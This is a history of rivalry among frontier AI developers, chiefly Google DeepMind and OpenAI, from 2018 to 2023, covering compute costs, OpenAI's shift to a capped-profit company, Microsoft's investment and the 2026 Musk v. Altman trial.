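# Competition between frontier AI developers and the rivalry of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2018 to 2023

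## Who was competing, and for what?

Between 2018 and 2023, a few companies competed to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Two of them, DeepMind and OpenAI, had declared that they aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable intellectual work. DeepMind had Google's money and computers. OpenAI was a small laboratory in San Francisco whose founders wanted Google to have a competitor. By 2023, Google had reorganised its research in response to OpenAI's products.

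A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. An *incumbent* is a large, established technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, with its own revenue, data centres and customers. Google was both. OpenAI was a frontier developer with almost no revenue, and Microsoft was an incumbent whose own laboratories had not kept up, which largely explains why they became partners.

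### The laboratories and their backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game entrepreneur before he took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Kahn (2020), in *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.*, thought this mission close to ridiculous on its face. It seemed less ridiculous in 2013, when DeepMind showed a program that had taught itself seven old Atari games and played three of them at a superhuman level. Google bought the company in January 2014, when it had no product and no revenue. Google would not disclose the price. The AFP report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million, and Kahn gives $650 million. Facebook, which had also wanted DeepMind,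 set up its own laboratory under the researcher Yann LeCun. According to Fortune (2019), the purchase set off an expensive race in Silicon Valley for AI specialists.

Google now owned two AI laboratories. Google Brain had started inside the company in 2011, and its research went into search, translation and advertising. In 2017 Brain invented the transformer, a design for neural networks (software, loosely modelled on the brain, that learns from examples). According to Google DeepMind's account of its own history, the transformer underpins almost all *large language models*, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then write, answer questions and follow instructions. Brain and DeepMind stayed separate for nine years, during which DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more independence from Google. Google merged them in April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google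 merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest move to keep from falling behind. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit and, in a published note to staff, asked for "greater speed" and simpler decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023).

OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, hired away from Google Brain, was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Musk left the board in February 2018, weeks after telling his colleagues that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. A year later OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns and remained under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft invested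 $1 billion in it in July 2019, which Kahn read as a quiet admission that Microsoft's own efforts were falling short. PC Gamer reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has since agreed in testimony that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015.

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president for research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice-president for safety and policy, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. The company said its purpose was to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to steer and interpret. This research required a lot of computing power, as Anthropic (2021) said when it announced its first $124 million in funding, so the company was on course to become another frontier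 developer.

The laboratories drew on a small circle of investors, and many of the people who worried about a race had funded more than one of the competitors. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, had been an early investor in DeepMind. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested in Anthropic.

### Why OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight

Before Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis persuaded Musk over lunch at the SpaceX factory to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats to civilisation. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it, according to *The control key* (2023), an article in Time. He made money when Google bought the company, but could no longer monitor it as an investor.

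Tallinn recalled, in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, that Google's bid for DeepMind was not the highest and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. He added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations. Musk was a member of the board, which met once, at SpaceX in August 2015, with Hassabis, Schmidt, the Google co-founder Larry Page and the investor Reid Hoffman present. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) recounts that Musk concluded it was "basically bullshit".

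Altman had emailed Musk about AI before that meeting, on 25 May 2015, in a message that Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not", in which case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator, with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-like pay for the people who built it. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. That summer Altman brought Musk, Sutskever and Brockman together over dinner at a hotel in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI followed in December. The failed board meeting discredited the alternative of influencing Google from inside, but the founders already had the idea for OpenAI.

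Even if Altman was right that somebody would build AGI whatever he did, his argument leaves open how soon it would arrive and how carefully it would be built. A second laboratory hires from the same pool as the first, publishes results the first can use, and gives the first laboratory's managers a reason to hurry. If those effects are small, a well-intentioned rival improves the odds of a good winner with little downside, but if they are large, it may use up time that everyone needed for safety work. Altman wrote a month later that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but neither he nor Musk seems to have considered in those emails how their entry would affect the pace of development.

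Musk's own fears also called for different responses. Kahn reports that he worried that Google might build a superhuman intelligence and lose control of it, and also that any single corporation might control something so powerful. A competitor is a sensible response to monopoly but does little to prevent loss of control, since each laboratory could lose control of what it builds.

Musk testified in court in 2026 that Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, and that he had then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* quotes his answer as "An open-source nonprofit". OpenAI's lawyer responded that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit structure and left when he could not have full control, as Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) report in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk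 and Sam Altman trial*. The jury did not decide between these accounts because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. The emails from 2015 are better evidence than the testimony because they predate the dispute, although the parties' lawyers influenced which ones became public. They support Musk on the main point, that OpenAI's purpose from the start was to rival Google.

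OpenAI's openness was less settled than its name suggested. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents with the world and to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe, and Sutskever told his co-founders that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". The wording of the announcement also differs between copies. In the one that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced*, AI is to be spread as broadly "as is possible safely", while OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible".

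*Race dynamics* are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because rivals might get ahead. In their draft announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI's founders warned of a competitive race that would make safety hard to prioritise. *Safety practice* is what a developer does to find and reduce harm, including testing, internal review, safety research, published commitments, and delayed or limited release. In an early example from 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. It released the full model nine months later, having seen little abuse of the smaller versions. Kahn reports that several computer scientists accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer is being cautious or marketing itself.

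### What they competed for

The developers were competing to build AGI, but that was a distant goal. Day to day, they competed for the resources they needed to keep going, and the scarcest of these was *compute*, the computing power used to train or run a model. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk his estimates of how many graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks train, other laboratories had. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000, and that DeepMind allotted about 50 to each researcher and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. These are a competitor's guesses and may be well off. Sutskever argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train,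 because researchers lose the thread of longer experiments and choose a bigger model if a run finishes sooner. By this reasoning, a laboratory's hardware limited what it could discover.

Researchers were nearly as scarce. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and that its people were cornering recruits at the field's main conference. OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 a year each, and the day after the launch it added $100,000. This was still below the market rate. In February 2016 Brockman wrote in his notes that Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher he was trying to hire, was paid $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. One member of OpenAI's founding team had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Musk testified that Page and Google's other founder,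 Sergey Brin, tried repeatedly to keep Sutskever, and that Page never spoke to Musk again after Sutskever left.

AI developers needed capital for chips and salaries. Brockman had planned to announce a smaller sum for OpenAI, but Musk told him that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M" to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The founding announcement therefore said that donors had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. DeepMind's administrative expenses for 2018, which included staff and computing, were $746 million according to the British filings that Kahn cites, or about three-quarters of what OpenAI's backers had promised in total.

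Each of these inputs helps a developer get the others. Google paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind's researchers and their Atari result, and Google's capital then paid for the computers behind AlphaGo. When AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player in 2016, Kahn writes, the publicity gave Google's parent company an edge in hiring academics and perhaps in selling cloud computing. Compute also attracts researchers, since anyone who wants to try a very large experiment has to work where the machines are. An investor can also be the seller of compute. Part of Microsoft's $1 billion was bound to return to Microsoft, because OpenAI agreed to rent its computing only from Microsoft's cloud service.

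Competition for users came later. Google had billions of them from the start, and Brain's algorithms improved the search engine and maps they used. OpenAI had no significant product until 2020. A laboratory with customers can use their payments to buy compute, their numbers to reassure investors, and their questions and complaints to show its engineers what to fix.

This kind of cycle favours whoever is already ahead, and in 2015 that was Google by a wide margin. OpenAI, the newcomer, competed by offering a mission that Google could not. Musk told OpenAI's first employees that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side, and Altman reported that the new recruits were saying much the same about DeepMind's offers. The mission could make up for lower pay, up to a point, but not for a lack of money to buy chips.

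### Being ahead in capability and being ahead in deployment

A developer has a *capability lead* when it has the most capable model, even if the public can't use it. It has a *deployment lead* when its product is the most used or most visible, even if another developer has a better model. The two leads diverged in 2022. In April, Google described PaLM, a large language model whose published test results were better than those of OpenAI's GPT-3. Google had already shown LaMDA, a model for conversation, but the public could not freely use either model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and clearly took the deployment lead, regardless of how capable Google's internal models were.

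Anyone can see who leads in deployment, but a capability lead is partly hidden because the best model may be a finished one that its developer has not announced. Claims about who was "ahead" in a given month therefore deserve some suspicion. The distinction also matters for safety. A company can have a dangerous capability without exposing the public to it, and it can face intense pressure from a rival's product even when its own research is as good or better.

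### Main events, 2018 to 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Elon Musk leaves OpenAI's board |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the largest version |
| March 2019 | OpenAI creates its capped-profit company |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3 |
| May 2021 | Anthropic announces its first funding, $124 million |
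| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| April 2023 | Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind |
| December 2023 | Google releases Gemini, the merged unit's first flagship model |

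## Why did insiders think in 2018 that OpenAI could not keep up with Google?

Early in 2018, some of the people closest to OpenAI expected it to lose to Google because they believed AGI would take far more compute than a charity could buy. Musk held this view most strongly, but Andrej Karpathy made the fullest argument for it, in an email to Musk that later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Karpathy was a founding researcher at OpenAI who had left in 2017 to run Tesla's AI work. He correctly judged that OpenAI needed an enormous amount of money, though he misjudged who could supply it.

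### How compute became the problem

OpenAI's worry about keeping up with Google developed over time. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that these came from top people, and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017, he thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI published both messages in December 2024 in a reply to Musk's claims (OpenAI, 2024). In the second, he explained that extra machines used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once but not finish one very large experiment sooner, so a university group could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to use hundreds of processors together on a single experiment, which could be 100 times bigger than one machine could handle in a similar time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory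 needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

OpenAI ran into this limit while training a program to play the video game Dota 2. Each experiment on the one-on-one version took more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever expected the full five-on-five game to need experiments at least ten times as large. In July 2017 he asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. The hardware would cost up to $12 million, and running it for a year would cost another $5 million to $6 million. After that, he wrote, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, though he thought $10 billion would be enough to reach AGI.

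It was hard to see how a charity could raise billions of dollars, even if it could raise $12 million. Donors had supposedly committed $1 billion when OpenAI launched, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI (March 2024).

Musk and the other founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, but could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that his terms would give him a path to one. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. They told him it would remain one. Two days later, Shivon Zilis, a liaison between Musk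 and OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions.

### Karpathy's argument

On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had 83, and Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT came next with 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called the count indicative but imperfect, since some companies care less about publishing. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever that afternoon and told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He added that everyone except Google would end up irrelevant without immediate and dramatic action. He asked Karpathy what they should do only after sending that message, so he had reached his conclusion before he saw the argument that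 people now associate with it.

Karpathy answered late that night. His reasoning can be set out as five premises:

1. Progress in AI comes mostly from compute, data and infrastructure. The core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and enough compute might be all that AGI requires.
2. A published algorithm gives its inventor little lasting advantage, because anyone can re-implement it almost immediately. Without scale it achieves little.
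3. Work at the frontier is expensive. DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016, leaving out compute, and were perhaps $500 million a year by 2018.
4. Google can easily afford this. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $20 billion in 2016, so DeepMind would take some 2.5% of that even if it never earned anything.
5. OpenAI was burning cash, and its way of raising money could not reach the scale needed to compete.

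OpenAI could therefore compete only if it attached itself to a very large source of cash. Karpathy also saw a worse possibility than losing, which was that OpenAI might be helping Google, the company its founders wanted to offset, "for free". If OpenAI could not compete but kept publishing its research, Google could copy each advance and run it on far more machines. Hassabis, at OpenAI's main rival, had already objected to its openness for a different reason. In a January 2016 email to Musk, which Internal Tech Emails (2026) reproduces in *Steve Jobs and hiring*, he argued that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world.

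He considered two ways to get the cash. OpenAI could become a for-profit company, which would attract investors. But building a product from scratch would take a long time and distract the researchers, and the investors might push the company in the wrong direction. He preferred a merger of some kind with Tesla, which already mass-produced cars with an onboard computer and a permanent internet connection. If OpenAI helped it finish a self-driving system within two or three years, Tesla could sell many more cars and spend the revenue on AI. He thought that Apple or Amazon would be too different in culture to be a partner, and he could see no other option that might reach Google's level of capital within a decade.

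Karpathy worked for Tesla and was writing to Musk, its chief executive, which is a reason to discount this part of his advice. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right". He added that even with Tesla's money, the probability of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

### Brockman's reply and the other options

Brockman had answered Musk's "certain failure" message earlier that evening. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course but wanted to do it by expanding OpenAI itself. He proposed that over three years it build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team in the field, and grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020. He rejected conference papers as a measure because OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write them. By his count, the past five years had produced two major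 demonstrations of working systems: DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, and the Dota player built by OpenAI, which had a small fraction of DeepMind's budget.

He also thought that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground. To keep it, he thought OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and refuse to risk the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. This was a serious answer to the recruitment problem, since he believed that OpenAI lost candidates almost entirely over pay. It was a weaker answer to the compute problem, because he also reported that potential backers had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing.

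The founders had meanwhile been considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. One version would apparently have let buyers pay for compute in advance. Members of OpenAI's safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support the sale because he expected it to destroy OpenAI's credibility. Brockman told him the others had been coming to the same view.

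OpenAI's leaders also rejected a merger with Tesla. By their account, it would have brought a budget of $1 billion immediately and more later, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already raised a more fundamental objection the previous September, when discussing whether to buy the chip start-up Cerebras through Tesla. They objected that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns conflicted with OpenAI's mission to benefit everyone.

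Musk resigned in February 2018. He told staff at a farewell meeting that Tesla would expand its own AI work and might recruit the same engineers, according to testimony by Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Achiam recalled him adding that he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to go his own way to move faster.

Five weeks later, Zilis told Musk that Altman had found four or five large companies that might invest with their returns capped at 50 times their investment. They seemed willing to accept the cap just for access to the technology. In December Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language, that he hoped to have a good dialogue program within a year, and that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Musk replied that it sounded good. Nine days later, on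 26 December, he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not help because OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI settled on Altman's structure and announced it in March 2019. The existing nonprofit would control a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees shares in its profits. OpenAI limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment, double the figure that Zilis had reported a year earlier, and expected to set lower limits in later rounds. Any returns above the limit would belong to the nonprofit.

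In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, the founders said that they expected to need many billions of dollars, had not managed to raise that much as a nonprofit, and feared that becoming an ordinary for-profit company would mean giving up the mission. To protect the mission, they required investors and employees to agree that the company's obligations under its Charter, the statement of principles OpenAI published in 2018, came before their own returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

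Few investments return 100 times the original amount, so a cap at that level would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Until then, its investors had the usual reasons to want growth. The rules about control addressed Karpathy's worry about investor pressure more directly, provided the board was willing and able to use them. Musk's only comment on the draft was a request to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company. Microsoft invested its $1 billion four months later.

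### How well the argument held up

The premise about capital has proved the most accurate. DeepMind's British filings for 2018 show that Karpathy's guess about its costs was in the right range. OpenAI's leaders came to agree with him. Vanian (2019) wrote in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that Microsoft's $1 billion was tiny compared with what the laboratory would need. In an October 2020 email listed by Internal Tech Emails, Altman wrote that they could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars".

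Musk's "0%" is harder to judge because he made it conditional on OpenAI's resources staying as they were. They changed within seven months, so strictly speaking the forecast was never tested. But he also said that OpenAI needed billions every year, immediately, and that was too pessimistic. GPT-3 put OpenAI at the frontier of language models. When OpenAI described it in May 2020, the company had raised about $135 million in donations, $1 billion from Microsoft and smaller sums from its first private investors. Musk had told Sutskever in 2016 that he found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be a sensible rule for running a company, but it will bias forecasts about rivals.

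The paper count was poor evidence even at the time. A count of submissions mostly measures how many researchers an organisation employs and whether it rewards them for publishing, and it includes papers that the conference rejected. It also fits badly with Karpathy's argument. If progress depends on compute, and anyone can copy a published algorithm, then publishing the most algorithms should give a laboratory little advantage. A small laboratory that devotes most of its computers to one promising idea will barely show up in such a count, and OpenAI later did roughly this with language models.

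Karpathy was right that published ideas travel quickly, but he considered only copying from OpenAI to Google. The most valuable free transfer of the period went the other way, when OpenAI built its language models on Google Brain's transformer. Free copying helps whichever laboratory is readier to devote its compute to the copied idea, which need not be the richest one. His fear that OpenAI might be "making things worse" has held up in a different sense. Musk said in July 2026 that his attempt to offset Google may have backfired by speeding up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

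The claim that only Tesla could pay was wrong, and Musk had evidence against it by late March 2018, when Zilis told him about the interested companies. Karpathy had looked for a parent company that would own OpenAI and fund it from its profits. He seems not to have considered that a large company might pay for access to the research without owning the laboratory, or that another established company with a weak position in AI would have reason to want a competitor to Google. He did not mention Microsoft. His timetable for Tesla was also wrong, since its cars still needed a human driver in 2021. Musk started an AGI competitor, xAI, in March 2023 as a company separate from Tesla.

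Karpathy's doubts about the for-profit route look better founded. Almost five years passed between his email and the release of ChatGPT. A company that depended on early sales would have struggled to survive that long, so OpenAI needed investors who were prepared to wait.

The optimists at OpenAI were unreliable forecasters too. In July 2017 Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and he expected OpenAI to solve adversarial examples, small changes to an image that fool a classifier, by the end of August. Researchers were still working on both problems years later. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, by about 2021. The sceptics and the optimists correctly expected compute to decide the outcome, but neither group could accurately predict what it would produce or when.

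### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He also named Microsoft as a defendant. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* that much of Musk's testimony concerned the founders' search for enough money to compete with Google.

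Both sides at the trial appealed to the need for a rival to Google. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, told the jury he had believed he was funding a benefit for all of humanity (Gold and colleagues). He argued that a closed, profit-seeking OpenAI was no longer the counterweight he had paid for. OpenAI replied that it could not have rivaled Google without investors, and that Musk had known this. Altman testified that he almost did not start the company because Google seemed so far ahead in 2015 (Gold and Delouya, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). The founders, including Musk, had decided that they needed a for-profit entity to hire the best people and raise large sums (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

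Much of this pessimism assumed that coming second to Google would be worth little. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead over everyone else, ABC News reported. If he is right, Musk's talk of irrelevance in 2018 makes sense. But if several laboratories can stay close together at the frontier, OpenAI could have been a useful counterweight with much less money than Google had.

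OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, claimed that Musk had left over control. Musk disputed this and testified that he wanted to concentrate on SpaceX and Tesla, according to *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026). The best evidence of his reasons is an email he sent to Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve and whom he had no obvious reason to mislead. In the email, reproduced in TechYes' *Gabe newell kojima musk v altman*, Musk wrote that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could gather the resources to be an effective counterweight and had decided to attempt it through Tesla. This fits the messages of January and December 2018. It is also compatible with Savitt's version, since Musk may have wanted control because he doubted the people in charge.

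In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his diary that they could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit. "[I]f three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie," he continued, in an extract that Fortune (2026) printed. (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose.) OpenAI did need capital, but the diary shows that Brockman wanted a for-profit company while Musk was hearing otherwise, and that he was thinking about his own wealth as well as the cost of compute.

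The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours on 18 May 2026 and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP reports in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The judge had earlier refused to dismiss the case as too late because Musk presented a different sequence of events, the Daily Journal notes. He testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but objected when it overshadowed the nonprofit, as KTVU reported in its *Live updates* (2026). But the emails show that he heard about the capped investments in March 2018 and received the draft announcement a year later.

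The jury did not rule on three questions that *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) lists as being before the court: whether the founders' assurances to Musk had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's restructuring violated it, and whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. It also did not need to decide whether OpenAI could have matched Google as a nonprofit. Both sides claimed more than the verdict established. Savitt said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". Law360 reports in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and insisted that nobody following the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He said he would appeal.

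## Why did large companies finance the labs, and how much control did they gain?

Musk's lawsuit also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders break their promises. The jurors did not need to decide that claim because they found that he had sued too late, as Law360 notes. The case made public a lot of Microsoft's internal correspondence, which shows why Microsoft funded OpenAI despite having its own AI researchers. By 2019, Microsoft's executives believed they were years behind Google in training large models and that catching up alone would be slow and risky.

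Google owned DeepMind outright, while Microsoft licensed OpenAI's technology, had OpenAI as a very large customer and could veto some of its decisions. Both laboratories tried to keep their backers from controlling AGI. DeepMind sought a new legal structure but never got it, and OpenAI wrote an exception for AGI into its contracts with Microsoft, which it later gave up in negotiations.

### Microsoft's early doubts

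Satya Nadella learned of OpenAI's founding from the public announcement, which listed Amazon's cloud business among the donors, and asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's case, found that OpenAI was getting $50 million of Amazon's computing for $10 million. In 2016 Microsoft offered a similar discount and won OpenAI as a customer. It did so mostly for marketing. An internal presentation from that August described the deal as a way to bring prestige, developers and start-ups to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which was a distant second to Amazon's.

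OpenAI used up the discounted computing quickly. In August 2017 Nadella congratulated Altman on the Dota 2 project, and Altman replied by asking for more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, of which OpenAI could pay only part. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* quotes the executives' discussion, which ran until January 2018. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead, although he thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or other customers. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, thought the deal made sense only if it directly produced at least $500 million in extra revenue, according to Windows Central.

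Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (graphics processors). Microsoft was selling computing to OpenAI at a loss and getting no access to its technology in return. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, had suggested to Brockman that they work together on AI that extends people's abilities instead of beating them at games, but had sensed little interest.

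The executives were also afraid to say no. Horvitz's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon, criticise Microsoft in public and then share a big innovation with Microsoft's competitors. Scott expected much the same. Microsoft refused anyway in early 2018, evidently because it didn't think avoiding that risk justified spending several hundred million dollars. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google and for a while paid for computers from the company it had been founded to offset.

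Two months later Scott heard that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm. He wondered in an email whether its big donors knew, since he couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed business. Musk's lawyers used this email as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. Scott testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to make the offer, and that the donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman, his friend and a member of Microsoft's board. Later that year he learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman was investing in the new company, as GeekWire reported from the trial.

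### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Microsoft's view changed when its own engineers tried to copy BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. BERT was built on the transformer, and its larger version had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On 12 June 2019, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates in the email exchange *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) that Microsoft had the template for the model but had taken about six months to train it, because its infrastructure was not up to the task. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had gained a year to put the model into products and start on bigger ones.

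Scott could see the effects in Google's products. One measure Microsoft used to compare how the two search engines answered questions had jumped by 10 percentage points in Google's favour, and Gmail's sentence completion was getting "scarily good". Microsoft had capable people in its search, vision and speech teams, but the core deep-learning groups within them were very small and, even with more money, would need time to learn how to work at scale. He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. He also admitted that he had dismissed DeepMind's and OpenAI's game-playing programs as stunts and overlooked the infrastructure the labs had built to produce them.

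Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal. It became public five years later, heavily redacted, as evidence in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Scott was arguing for an investment, so he had some reason to make the gap look large. But he was admitting his own company's weakness to two people who could check, and he gave a specific figure of six months. The email also supports Karpathy's argument of the previous year, with a qualification. Anyone could re-implement a published algorithm, but even Microsoft could not do it quickly without the right machines and the people to run them.

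The public parts of the email are more about Google than about OpenAI. Nadella testified that he and Scott had also come to believe that OpenAI's work on transformers and language models was more promising than the alternatives. Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. In a confidential memo that June, Scott and Hood told Microsoft's board that this would be "time-consuming and risky". They added that Azure needed a customer from whose demands Microsoft could learn what infrastructure to build. Google had such a customer in its own laboratories. Within six months of the deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

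### What Microsoft's money bought

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercialising its "pre-AGI technologies". Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but was not obliged to. The partners thus agreed from the start that Microsoft's commercial rights would stop at AGI, which OpenAI described as a system that could master more fields than any one person, at the level of a world expert. This probably seemed a small concession in 2019, since few people expected such a system within the term of an ordinary contract.

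OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, but Hood doubted that the cap would constrain anyone because it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies. She expected Microsoft to make money mainly by selling computing to OpenAI. If she was right, the cap did little to limit Microsoft's interest in OpenAI's growth, because it didn't apply to cloud revenue.

Microsoft also gained the power to block some changes at OpenAI. Certain "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, mergers and dissolution, needed approval from a majority of the outside partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, and later 98%, so no such decision could pass without its approval. Michael Wetter, who handled corporate deals at Microsoft, testified that it had never turned down a request. That may mean Microsoft did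 not interfere, or that OpenAI never asked for anything it expected Microsoft to refuse. These rights did not let Microsoft choose OpenAI's directors or chief executive.

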